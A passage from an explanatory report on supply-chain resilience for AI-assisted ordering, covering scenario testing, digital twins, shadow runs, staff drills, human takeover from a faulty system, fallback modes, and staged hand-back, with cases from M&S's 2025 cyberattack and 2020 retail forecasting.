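None of these steps requires estimating how likely a disruption is. Simchi-Levi and colleagues argue that the damage often depends on how long a disruption lasts rather than what caused it, and that the practical responses to different causes are often the same. A disruption at 2,773 of the 4,534 sites would have caused no loss at the time of the analysis, while a disruption at 408 would have caused a very large one. Some of the sites where a disruption would have done the most damage made cheap parts, including a sensor that Ford's buyers had given little attention because the company spent little on it.

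Ford still needs some idea of how likely a disruption is to decide how much to spend on protection, but it can concentrate on the sites where a disruption would matter. *Disruption Risk Mitigation in Supply Chains* (Gao, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2019) later added probabilities to the method.

Suppliers may also be too optimistic about how quickly they would recover. The project therefore calculated time to survive first, which doesn't depend on suppliers' estimates. If Ford could survive for 30 weeks without a site that expects to recover in four, an error of a few weeks hardly matters, but if it could survive for only one week, it needs to question the estimate closely. According to Supply Chain Dive, time to survive is longer than time to recover at every site in a resilient supply chain.

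### Adding the time people take

Ford's model assumes that the company responds in the best possible way. In practice, staff first have to notice the problem and agree on what to do. Suppose the invented wholesaler buys all its flour from one mill, which stops delivering without warning. The flour in stock lasts nine days. Staff take three days to notice the problem, two to agree on a response, and six to switch to another mill and receive its flour.

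days without stock = days to notice + days to agree + days to switch − days the stock lasts

That gives 3 + 2 + 6 − 9 = 2 days of empty shelves. A drill might show that the warehouse records missed deliveries but does not report them to anyone, and that only one manager can approve a new supplier. If the wholesaler fixes both problems and staff practise until noticing and agreeing take two days in total, the new flour arrives after eight days, with a day to spare.

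Holding two more days of flour would also close the gap, but noticing and agreeing faster would help with other suppliers too. The wholesaler should base the calculation on its lowest stock level between deliveries, because the mill could stop on a day when much less than nine days' flour is left.

Drills can't prevent every shortage. If demand triples when the mill stops, nine days of flour lasts only three, and even the faster team leaves the shelves empty for five days. The planners would have to ration. By the end of day 2, when they have agreed what to do, grocers have taken six days' worth of flour, leaving three. If the planners then limit grocers to half their usual quantity, the remaining flour lasts six more days, until the new delivery. The wholesaler would find this out only by testing the mill stoppage and the jump in demand together.

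### Building a scenario library

Both the staff and the system need testing. Pogna's second focus group, made up of experts in AI and supply chains, recommended inventing extreme events that are missing from past data, including unlikely combinations. They wanted to agree in advance what the system should do in each case. A test with an agreed outcome would expose a dangerous response to a rare event that an average score could hide.

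The wholesaler can build its library from effects, with a mild and a severe version of each:

| Effect | Mild version | Severe version | What the system should do in the severe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier is gone | 1 week | 10 weeks | Stop counting its undelivered orders and pass its products to a planner |
| Demand jumps | Twice last year's | Five times last year's | Hold orders above twice the usual quantity for approval |
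| Sea deliveries slow down | 40 days | 60 days | Alert a planner when expected arrival dates change |
| Sales data stop | 1 day | 5 days | Treat the missing days as unknown, not as zero sales |
| A tariff raises costs | 10% | 60% | Ask a planner before choosing a supplier |

Each of the five effects can be mild or severe, which makes ten scenarios. The effects also form ten pairs, each with four combinations of mild and severe, which adds 40 more. A computer can run all 50 overnight. Some scenarios should also include late or missing records, because the focus group wanted tests with poor data as well as unusual events.

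The focus group also suggested a cut-off to keep the library from growing without limit. The wholesaler could leave out scenarios in which no decision would make a difference, such as every supplier closing at once. Likelihood is a poor basis for a cut-off because nobody can estimate it well for rare events.

InventoryBench, the set of simulated ordering problems from Baek and colleagues, is a working example of such a library. The formula that missed sudden shifts in demand worked well with long, predictable delivery times, while the language models sometimes treated random noise as a shift. The wholesaler should therefore include some uneventful weeks, in which the right response is to carry on as usual.

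One expert Pogna interviewed warned against using every scenario to adjust the system, because it might then handle only those cases well. The wholesaler could use 35 of its 50 scenarios for adjustments and keep 15 for the final test. Buyers and warehouse staff should first check that all 50 are realistic, since the people who build the tests may not know.

### A digital twin, then a shadow run

The wholesaler can run the scenarios in a digital twin, a simulation of its real operation that it keeps current with the latest data. Suppose the system forecasts coconut milk sales from the average of the past seven days. In the twin, sales data stop for three days and the system counts them as zero. The forecast falls from 20 cases a day to 80 ÷ 7, or about 11.4, and the order becomes

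(80 ÷ 7) × (35 + 7) + 160 − 300 − 560 = −220 cases

The system therefore orders nothing instead of 140 cases. The twin can simulate the next few weeks in minutes to test whether planners would notice before the stock ran out. The focus group wanted tests to cover everything from detecting the problem to acting on it and undoing mistakes.

A system that passes can then run in shadow, where it receives live data and makes decisions but can't carry them out. Planners or the old software still place the real orders, and the wholesaler compares these with the system's decisions. The focus group cited Dutch Railways as an example of this approach, with real disturbances such as staff shortages and faulty trains. The wholesaler could do a shadow run before installing a new version or raising an autonomy level.

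A shadow run with no disruptions proves little about how the system would handle one. If disruptions occur at random twice a year on average, a three-month run has about a 61% chance of including none. Also, when the system and the planners disagree on an order, the wholesaler sees only the result of the one it placed and has to estimate the result of the other.

Pogna gives each method of preparation a priority that depends on the system's autonomy level:

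| Autonomy level | Invented scenarios | Digital twin | Recognising unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4: a person decides | Low | Low | Low |
| 5–6: the system acts unless a person withholds approval or vetoes | High | Medium | High |
| 7: the system acts, then reports | High | High | High |

From level 5, the thesis requires invented scenarios and the ability to recognise unfamiliar conditions, and at level 7 it requires all three methods. A level 7 system that detects unfamiliar conditions should drop to level 5 or lower, so that a person has to approve its decisions. The wholesaler's weekly reorders of tinned goods would need all three methods.

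The methods Pogna calls "training capabilities" prepare the AI rather than the staff. They have low priority at levels 1 to 4 on the assumption that a person will catch bad advice. That person may have automation bias or may never have seen a disruption, so staff need drills at every level. The priorities, like the thesis's ceiling at level 7, are based on expert opinion.

### How a simulation can mislead

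A digital twin's reliability depends on its assumptions, and those about people are often the weakest. One of Pogna's interviewees said that twins tend to break down once uncertainty or human behaviour is involved. Suppose a wholesaler rations flour, and the twin assumes that grocers will keep ordering what they need. A real grocer who needs 10 bags and expects to receive half of any order may ask for 20. If every grocer does this, orders double although nobody is selling more bread, and a system that forecasts from orders will buy twice as much flour as it should.

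Other companies' behaviour matters too. In the twin, a second mill might always have flour to sell, but Simchi-Levi and colleagues point out that a supplier that fails one customer has probably failed others, and those customers may all turn to the same backup. Switching mills could then take 12 days instead of six, and the drilled team would be without flour for five days instead of having a day to spare.

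To reduce these errors, the wholesaler can replay a past disruption and check whether the twin produces roughly the shortages that occurred. It can also vary the assumptions it is least sure of, such as how much grocers over-order and how much the second mill can supply. A plan that works only if the second mill has unlimited flour isn't ready. Detailed twins are expensive, and the same interviewee thought building one was now almost more work than giving a model more data. A spreadsheet with 20 important products may be enough for a small company's first tests.

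### Why drills should include surprises

Staff can perform a familiar drill perfectly and still fail in a real emergency. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a study in which Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 working airline pilots emergencies in a Boeing 747 simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways. Geven explained that routine drills don't include practice in recognising the many forms an emergency can take.

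Varied, unpredictable practice can greatly improve how people handle new problems. In a Dutch flight simulator, 20 airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures for about half an hour. Ten knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would fail, and the faults, timing and wind kept changing. All 20 then faced a new combination of engine and rudder problems. Nine of the ten who had practised with surprises landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had known which failure to expect.

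The pilots also faced a false speed reading, which neither group had practised, and the groups performed about equally well. The surprises had helped pilots apply what they had practised to a new case, but there was no sign that they had improved pilots' handling of surprises in general. This supports rehearsing by effect. A planner who has practised losing a supplier in several different ways may cope better with a new cause of that loss, but probably won't be better prepared for a failure of the sales data. The groups were small. They were also tested soon after the practice, so the benefit could fade.

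Pilots may also have more to gain from surprise training than planners. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* distinguishes events that startle people because they are sudden, loud or threatening from events that surprise them because they are rare or hard to explain. A planner who can no longer reach a mill by phone may be surprised but is unlikely to be startled.

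### Three exercises for staff

The simplest exercise is a table-top, in which staff sit together and describe what they would do as a story unfolds. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, on the response to a terrorist attack, notes that table-tops are relatively easy to organise and that guidance recommends them before live drills. The wholesaler's data analyst could run one with this script:

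| Time in the story | What the planners learn |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The mill's lorry has not arrived |
| Monday, 2 p.m. | Nobody answers the mill's phone |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | Two grocers triple their flour orders |
| Tuesday, 3 p.m. | The system's daily report shows nothing unusual |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Another mill offers half the usual quantity, for payment in advance |

The planners and the senior planner play themselves, the analyst plays the mills and grocers, and the internal auditor notes the times and decisions. The planners have to say who would report the missing lorry, who could approve the payment and which grocers would go short. If someone says "I'd call the supplier", the auditor should ask them to find the number.

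The second exercise is a live drill with the system switched off. Hospitals have run such drills for computer failures, and their scripts are good models. The script in *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* specifies what has failed (orders and medical records), what still works (the network and internal communications) and which emergency programs staff can use. Staff then take seven simulated patients of varying complexity from registration to payment.

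To prepare for such a drill, a German university hospital spent eight months finding out which work depended on computers and developing ways to do it without them, according to *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals*. In radiology, for example, staff could still take X-rays and view them at the machine, but they would lose the image archive and need paper request forms. *When all computers shut down*, a paper about a cyber-attack on a hospital, recommends keeping blank paper forms in every department and warns that contact lists stored on computers may be inaccessible.

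At the wholesaler, the drill could last half a day and cover 40 products, including some with lost shipments or new suppliers. The planners would lose access to the system's forecasts and orders and work from delivery notes, stock counts and phone calls. They would switch the other products to a fallback, such as repeating last week's orders. As on the manual half-days, the system would still send the real orders.

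The third exercise is harder because the system stays on but is wrong. The analyst gives the planners a copy of the usual screen, from which nothing can reach a supplier. For example, every shipment from one port might be lost while the system still counts them as on their way. No warning appears. Unlike the seeded errors in daily work, this fault affects many orders at once, and the planners have to recognise the pattern, tell someone with enough authority and stop the affected orders.

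The planners should know the month of this drill but not the day or the fault. Some odd-looking figures should be correct, as in the training course. The team also needs an agreed phrase that means "this is real", in case a real problem arises during the drill.

### Measuring the drills

The most useful measures are the times in the flour example. To measure how long staff take to notice a problem, the auditor can put the first sign of it where it would normally appear, for example by sending a test message to the reports inbox on a Monday morning, and record when someone acts on it. The exercise has to run in real time. *Negative transfer of training*, a simulator study of pilots, suggests that practising at one's own pace may be a hazard if it contrasts too sharply with real surprises, where the pilot can't set the pace.

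Timing each step of a rehearsal separately shows where the delays are. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes how a hospital used 90 minutes of planned maintenance to try out its emergency prescription system. Nurses took about eight minutes on average to confirm a prescription, the receiving department took another seven to verify it, and the whole process took almost 19. But staff had advance notice and issued only 22 prescriptions between 2 a.m. and 3:30 a.m., so the process could be far slower during a sudden failure at midday. The wholesaler could also rehearse its emergency procedures during planned software maintenance.

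A plan for the year might look like this:

| | Table-top | System off | System on but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Frequency | Four times a year | Twice a year | Twice a year |
| Speed | Time to agree on a response | Time per order | Time to the first report and to stopping the orders |
| Quality | Missing contacts, unclear authority | Wrong quantities, products forgotten | Wrong orders let through, good orders stopped |

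This takes 24 hours a year for each planner, or 120 hours for all five, which costs £3,600 at £30 an hour. The frequency is a judgement. *Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills*, a pilot study in Saudi Arabia, recommends frequent drills, for example twice a year. The wholesaler could hold them less often if its times stay short, and more often after several planners leave.

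Each exercise should end with a debriefing, in which the team discusses what people saw, what they thought was happening and what delayed them. *"A debriefer must be neutral" and other debriefing myths* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) in which debriefings improved performance by 20 to 25% on average. *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017), another meta-analysis, combined 51 articles on controlled experiments with 8,439 participants and found that teamwork training produced a medium-sized improvement in team performance.

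There is weaker evidence that a good drill predicts a good response to a real disruption. Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014), in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, note that organisations have evaluated public health exercises inconsistently and that little research explains how the results support conclusions about real emergencies. The wholesaler should therefore compare its drill times with its response times in every real disruption, however small.

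It should also assign each problem that a drill reveals to a named person with a deadline, then run another drill with the same effect but a different cause. If the flour drill showed that only one manager could approve a new supplier, the next might involve a fire at a sugar refinery while that manager is on holiday. If planners respond quickly to a second flour drill but slowly to the sugar one, they have probably memorized the flour drill rather than learned how to replace a supplier.

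## Taking over in a disruption and handing back to the system

In a real disruption, planners first have to decide whether to take over, a decision already made for them in a drill. This is much easier when the system is down, because somebody soon notices that orders have stopped. It is harder when the system is making wrong decisions, because it keeps sending orders that may look normal.

### Missing advice and wrong advice

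Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared two ways a decision aid can fail in a simulated process-control task. The aid gave participants correct advice for several trials, then, without warning, gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. A control group never had an aid. Correct advice made people faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. When the advice was missing, people took longer and were somewhat less accurate. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more.

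When advice is missing, people know they have to find the answer themselves, but wrong advice gives them a plausible answer, so they may stop looking. In *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*, Sebok, Wickens and Sargent built this difference into software that predicts how astronauts cope with failures. The software lowers its performance estimate if a display keeps showing data from a broken sensor, but not if the display goes blank or shows a large X.

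The effect can be large even among experts. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly from 82.3% to 45.5%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, though, participants followed an aid's recommended manoeuvre less often when it was wrong (56.6% of the time) than when it was right (75.3%).

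In unfamiliar conditions, a system is more likely to make an error than to stop working, and that error may be the first people have seen it make. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, argues that people respond worst to a system's first failure because they don't expect it at all.

Showing people the underlying data may help. Wickens describes experiments with 48 people with air traffic control experience. After a period of perfect advice, an aid told them to move an aircraft into the path of another. The half who had an extra display of the aircraft's altitudes coped with this first failure much better. But in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a more transparent version of the aid made no significant difference to how often people followed wrong advice. The benefit probably depends on whether the display shows the fact that contradicts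 the advice. For an order, that might be yesterday's sales or the ship's expected arrival date.

### When the system is gone: Marks and Spencer in 2025

Marks and Spencer (M&S), a British food and clothing retailer, had to manage without much of its software after a cyberattack. Its chairman, Archie Norman, described the first days to MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The attackers got in on 17 April 2025 by impersonating someone. M&S discovered them on the afternoon of 19 April, and its crisis team met at 10pm that day. The company then shut down many systems itself to contain the attack, although more than half of its systems were unaffected.

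Staff switched to manual forecasting, ordering and replenishment, according to M&S's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025). The shops stayed open and food sales for the half-year rose by 7.8%, but the operating margin on food fell from 5.1% to 2.0%, a drop worth roughly £140 million on sales of that size. M&S attributes the drop largely to price reductions and waste caused by allocating stock by hand, though higher taxes and a new packaging levy also raised the group's costs.

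M&S's *Reshaping for Growth* (2025) reports that food was also missing from shelves in the first weeks. Manual allocation can cause waste and shortages at once by sending too much to one shop and too little to another. M&S had finished introducing a new forecasting and ordering system only in the previous financial year, so many staff had probably used older methods quite recently. Even so, they could not match the software across so many products and shops.

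M&S had run simulations the year before, but Norman told MPs that they were nothing like the real attack. M&S's general counsel, Nick Folland, advised other companies to make sure they could run their business "on pen and paper". The results suggest that working this way will keep a food retailer trading, but that it is expensive.

### When the system is wrong: retailers in spring 2020

In spring 2020, retailers' software kept running, but its forecasts stopped making sense because the training data included no comparable upheaval in consumer behavior (Fortune, *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*, 2020). Nikki Baird of the retail software company Aptos told Smith (*Revisiting AI's role in retail*, 2020) that some companies turned their forecasting AI off. Others, such as Instacart, kept it on and fed it only recent data.

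With the software off, planners had to adjust forecasts from experience. Cornwell (2021), in *COVID-19's Forecasting Failure, and What We've Learned*, considers this understandable but often very slow and inaccurate. Cornwell was a consultancy executive and gives no figures. Experience of earlier emergencies didn't always help. Baird told Smith that H-E-B, a Texas grocer used to hurricanes and floods, had not foreseen the rush for toilet paper.

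Planners could also do harm by rejecting a forecast that was right. Greg Buzek, who runs a retail research firm, told Smith about an inventory system that suddenly recommended buying 20 to 30 times the normal quantity. One buyer decided this was wrong and cancelled the order, while another let it through. The first ran out of stock and lost the sales. Buzek doesn't name the companies, so the story is only an anecdote, but it shows why planners who take over shouldn't overrule every strange order.

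No one appears to have measured whether turning forecasts off worked better than feeding them recent data. Detailed public accounts of planners taking over after the tariff changes and shipping disruption of 2025 and 2026 also seem scarce. M&S's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026), for example, mention delayed shipments to the Middle East but do not describe how anyone changed the orders. The procedure below is therefore based on these cases, the experiments and arithmetic, and no company has tested it as a whole.

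### Who declares a takeover, and when

A planner should be able to declare a takeover for their own product group without asking anyone. The senior planner can declare one for the whole system. If only a director can do it, wrong orders will keep going out until someone reaches the director.

The planner doesn't need to be sure that the system is wrong. Suppose an unnecessary takeover costs the invented wholesaler £600 in planners' time and spoiled orders, and a necessary one saves £6,000 after its own costs. If p is the probability that the system is wrong, taking over is worthwhile when

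p × £6,000 > (1 − p) × £600

which means that p is greater than 600 ÷ 6,600, or about 9%. The threshold rises if planners often make good orders worse, as the buyer in Buzek's story did.

Few people can tell a probability of 9% from one of 15%, so the wholesaler should turn the threshold into signs that a planner can recognise:

- no orders have gone out an hour before a supplier's deadline;
- a condition has left its tested range, such as sales more than twice those of the same week last year;
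- the system has flagged more lines than the team can review that day;
- two independent reports describe the same problem.

The first sign shows that the system is gone, and any of the others could mean that it is wrong.

### Contain first, then diagnose

Once a planner has declared a takeover, the team should limit the damage before it looks for the cause. Finding the cause may take a day, and a system that places 10,000 order lines a day can do a lot of harm in that time. M&S shut its systems down before it knew the full extent of the attack.

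Planners can contain the problem by lowering the autonomy level in steps, only for the products involved:

1. Keep the system running, but limit each order to between half and twice the usual quantity.
2. Hold orders outside those limits until a planner approves them.
3. Replace the system's orders with those of a fallback mode, and hide the system's quantities.
4. Have planners work out the most important orders by hand.

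The team can start at any step, depending on how bad the signs are. Hiding the quantities in step 3 replaces wrong advice with no advice, which people handled better in Wickens and colleagues' experiment. The underlying sales and stock figures should stay visible.

The wholesaler also needs a written list of what the system may and may not do during a takeover. Practitioners in Pogna's first focus group drew up such boundaries for AI agents, under the headings "always allowed" and "never allowed". The wholesaler might always allow the system to reorder fresh food within the limits, and never allow it to change suppliers or cancel a planner's order.

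Holding orders is also risky, because if a planner has not decided by the supplier's deadline, the wholesaler orders nothing. The fallback order should therefore go out automatically at the deadline unless a planner has chosen something else.

### What each fallback mode can do wrong

A fallback mode can make matters worse if it doesn't suit the disruption. Suppose the wholesaler sells 100 packs of toilet paper a day, orders every evening, and receives each order six evenings later. The system forecasts from the average of the past seven days and keeps a safety margin of 800 packs. On Monday, panic buying raises sales to 300. The forecast rises to 900 ÷ 7, or about 129 a day. With 700 packs in the warehouse that evening and 500 on their way, the system calculates

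order = (900 ÷ 7) × (6 + 1) + 800 − 700 − 500 = 500 packs

Only 300 of the 500 ordered replace what the grocers bought. The system adds the other 200 because it forecasts that the coming week will be busier too. If sales are 300 again on Tuesday, it orders another 500. The table compares this automated ordering with four fallback modes.

| Mode | Packs ordered in two days | Compared with the 600 sold | Main danger |
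|---|---|---|---|
| System unchanged | 1,000 | 400 more | Too much stock if the panic ends |
| Last good plan: repeat last week's orders | 200 | 400 fewer | No response to the change |
| Simple formula: the same sum with the forecast fixed at 100 | 600 | Equal | Shortages if demand stays high |
| Cap: no more than twice the usual order | 400 | 200 fewer | Correct large orders blocked |
| Full stop | 0 | 600 fewer | Empty shelves |

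The simple formula does best here if the panic is short, because it replaces only what the wholesaler has sold. But if grocers kept wanting 300 packs a day, the formula would leave the wholesaler short on three days out of every seven, so someone has to check every few days whether the fixed forecast still makes sense.

Repeating the last good plan works when the system has crashed but demand is normal. A cap on order size is useful when nobody knows what is wrong, because it limits the damage from orders that are too large. It doesn't prevent orders that are too small, such as an order for zero units because the system counted missing sales data as zero, so the limits in step 1 include a minimum.

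Stopping all orders is unsafe for fresh food, though it is nearly safe for coconut milk, where two days without an order uses up 40 of the 160 cases in the safety margin. Suppose the wholesaler sells 200 crates of yoghurt a day, has 300 on Monday night, and receives each order the following evening. If it stops ordering on Monday and Tuesday, the yoghurt runs out around midday on Wednesday. An order placed that afternoon arrives on Thursday evening, so grocers go without 300 crates. The dairy may also have to throw away yoghurt it made for the missing orders. Stopping all orders makes sense only if the orders themselves are dangerous, for example because an attacker is placing them.

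### The wholesaler's first 48 hours

At 2 p.m. on Monday, a driver reports that three grocers want triple their usual toilet paper. The duty planner sees that the warehouse has already sold 220 packs, more than twice a normal day's total, and that pasta, rice, flour and tinned goods are also selling fast. At 2.20 p.m. the planner declares a takeover for all these goods, which make up 900 of the day's 10,000 lines. The software fixes their forecasts at last week's level, hides the system's quantities and holds the orders until 6 p.m.

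Ordering continues as normal for the other 9,100 lines. The yoghurt order goes out at 5 p.m. because it is within its limits. By 6 p.m. the planners have worked out 40 of the 900 held orders by hand, and the simple formula supplies the rest. At ten minutes an order, five planners could do at most 180 by hand in a full day, so they choose products likely to run out before the next delivery.

On Tuesday morning, they look for the cause. The stock really is gone, which rules out an error in the sales records, and the increase is spread over hundreds of accounts, which rules out a single large customer. Two planners then phone ten grocers, who all describe households stocking up after news of a possible lorry strike.

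The planners now have to ration, because at 300 packs a day the toilet paper will run out on Thursday, and Monday's order doesn't arrive until Sunday evening. From Wednesday, they limit each grocer to one and a half times what it bought before the panic, or 150 packs a day in total. That comes to 750 packs by Sunday evening, and the wholesaler will have 900 (500 in the warehouse plus 100 arriving on each of four evenings). Because the limit depends on earlier purchases, a grocer can't get more by exaggerating its order.

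On Tuesday afternoon, the planners tell suppliers what is happening. They ask the paper supplier for 300 packs a day for now, explain that they expect to return to 100, and ask for the most it could deliver. Without the explanation, the supplier might hold the order as a mistake or plan for a permanent increase. The planners also ask the dairy what it would do if the strike went ahead.

The senior planner sends two people home on time that evening so someone is rested on Wednesday. Norman told MPs that M&S's technology staff were sleeping three hours a night or less, and a tired planner is more likely to approve whatever is on the screen. At 2 p.m. on Wednesday, the team reviews the takeover and extends it for a day. The takeover doesn't end automatically, because that would return control to a system nobody had checked.

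### Keeping the crisis out of the training data

Before handing decisions back, the wholesaler must work out whether the system needs a repair, new training or neither. A wrong lead time or missing sales data only needs correcting. If grocers' habits have changed for good, the system has to learn the new pattern. If the panic has passed, the wholesaler mainly has to keep the system from learning the pattern of orders placed during it.

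Baird gave Smith the example of a system that concludes from 2020 that everybody shuts down in March and therefore stocks up on toilet paper the following year. The sales that come after a crisis can mislead it too. The wholesaler's records might look like this:

| Period | Recorded sales a day | What distorts them | Figure used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 300 | Households stock up | 100 |
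| Wednesday to Sunday | 150 | Stocking up, held down by rationing | 100 |
| Next three weeks | 70 | Households use up what they bought | 100 |
| After that | 105 | Nothing known | 105 |

Recorded sales in the first week average about 193 packs a day. If the system based its forecast on the same week last year, it would predict almost twice the normal demand. If planners corrected only that week's figures, the system would still learn from the three weeks of unusually low sales that followed.

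A system trained only on recent data learns mostly from the crisis, so when the panic ends, it will over-order until enough normal days have replaced the unusual ones in its training data.

The corrections depend on judgement, so the wholesaler should keep the original figures and record who changed them and why. A planner who replaces every unusual number could also erase a lasting change. If demand for toilet paper settled at 130 packs a day for two months, that would be the new normal, whatever started it. The original figures are also useful for testing how the system would handle the next panic.

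### Handing back one category at a time

The wholesaler first counts its stock, because records are likely to contain mistakes after days of manual orders and rationing. Then the system runs in shadow mode, generating orders that are not carried out, and planners compare these with what grocers turn out to need.

The team should agree on an error limit before the shadow run starts, since it is easy to excuse a bad result afterwards. The wholesaler might define a serious error as an order that would have emptied the shelf or left more than four weeks of extra stock, and hand a category back after 150 lines without one. If 2% of the system's orders contained serious errors, the chance of passing would be

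0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

If only one order in 1,000 did, the chance would be about 86%, so a sound system would usually pass the first time. The 150 lines should come from different products and days. One wrong lead time can spoil every order from a supplier, so 150 lines from one supplier on one day are much weaker evidence.

The wholesaler first hands back categories where demand has settled and mistakes cost little. Rice and flour might return in the second week and tinned goods in the third. Toilet paper returns only after households have used up their stocks. Each category goes back to level 5, where a planner approves every order, and then to level 7 with a tight cap. The cap returns to normal after another two weeks without a serious error. If one occurs, the category goes back a step.

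M&S also restored its services in phases, with home delivery of clothing in June 2025 and click and collect in August, though its statements include no error limit for its ordering software. After these services returned, it was still selling off excess seasonal clothing at reduced prices in the second half of the financial year. Even once a system is restored, planners may have to clear some of the stock left from the disruption themselves.

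After a disruption, the wholesaler may be less able than before to monitor the system and undo its mistakes, for example if two planners are on leave to recover. An exhausted team also has a strong reason to hand control back to the system too early. The internal auditor, who has not been placing orders, should therefore check the results before each category moves up a level.

### The review after the event

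The team should meet within a week or two of the hand-back, while people still remember what they were thinking. M&S planned a review run by an outside party, which can make it easier for staff to criticise their managers' decisions.

The review depends on the wholesaler's log of the takeover, which should record the times of the first sign, the declaration, the first limits on orders and the diagnosis. In the example, the declaration came 20 minutes after the driver's report, but the warehouse had probably been selling unusual amounts since the morning. For each order, the log should also contain the system's, the fallback's and the planner's quantities, the planner's reason, and the figures on the screen at the time. Later corrections must not overwrite those figures.

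The wholesaler can use these records to find out where manual work was worthwhile. Suppose planners worked out 200 orders by hand, and 90 turned out better than the simple formula's orders would have, 60 about the same and 50 worse. If most of the 90 were for products where someone had phoned the supplier, planners should spend the next takeover making calls and leave more of the arithmetic to the formula.

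Each override can also become a test case that records the inputs at the time, the system's order, the order that would have been right, and the evidence for it. The wholesaler can use these cases to test new versions of the system and to train planners, and should include overrides that made things worse. The order for 20 to 30 times the normal quantity would be an excellent case because it was right even though it looked absurd.

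The buyer had a reason to cancel that order. In an ordinary week, an order that size is usually a mistake, and checking it is part of the job. To judge the decision fairly, a company could show the same screen to two other buyers who don't know what happened. If they cancel the order too, the fault probably lies in the information or the time that buyers have. The company could then display customers' latest orders alongside the recommendation, or let buyers delay an order for an hour while they phone a shop.

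Managers should judge unnecessary takeovers in the same way. If the wholesaler tells planners to take over when the chance of a fault is only 9%, many takeovers will be unnecessary even when planners follow the rule perfectly. A manager who reprimands a planner for one of these teaches the whole team to wait longer next time.
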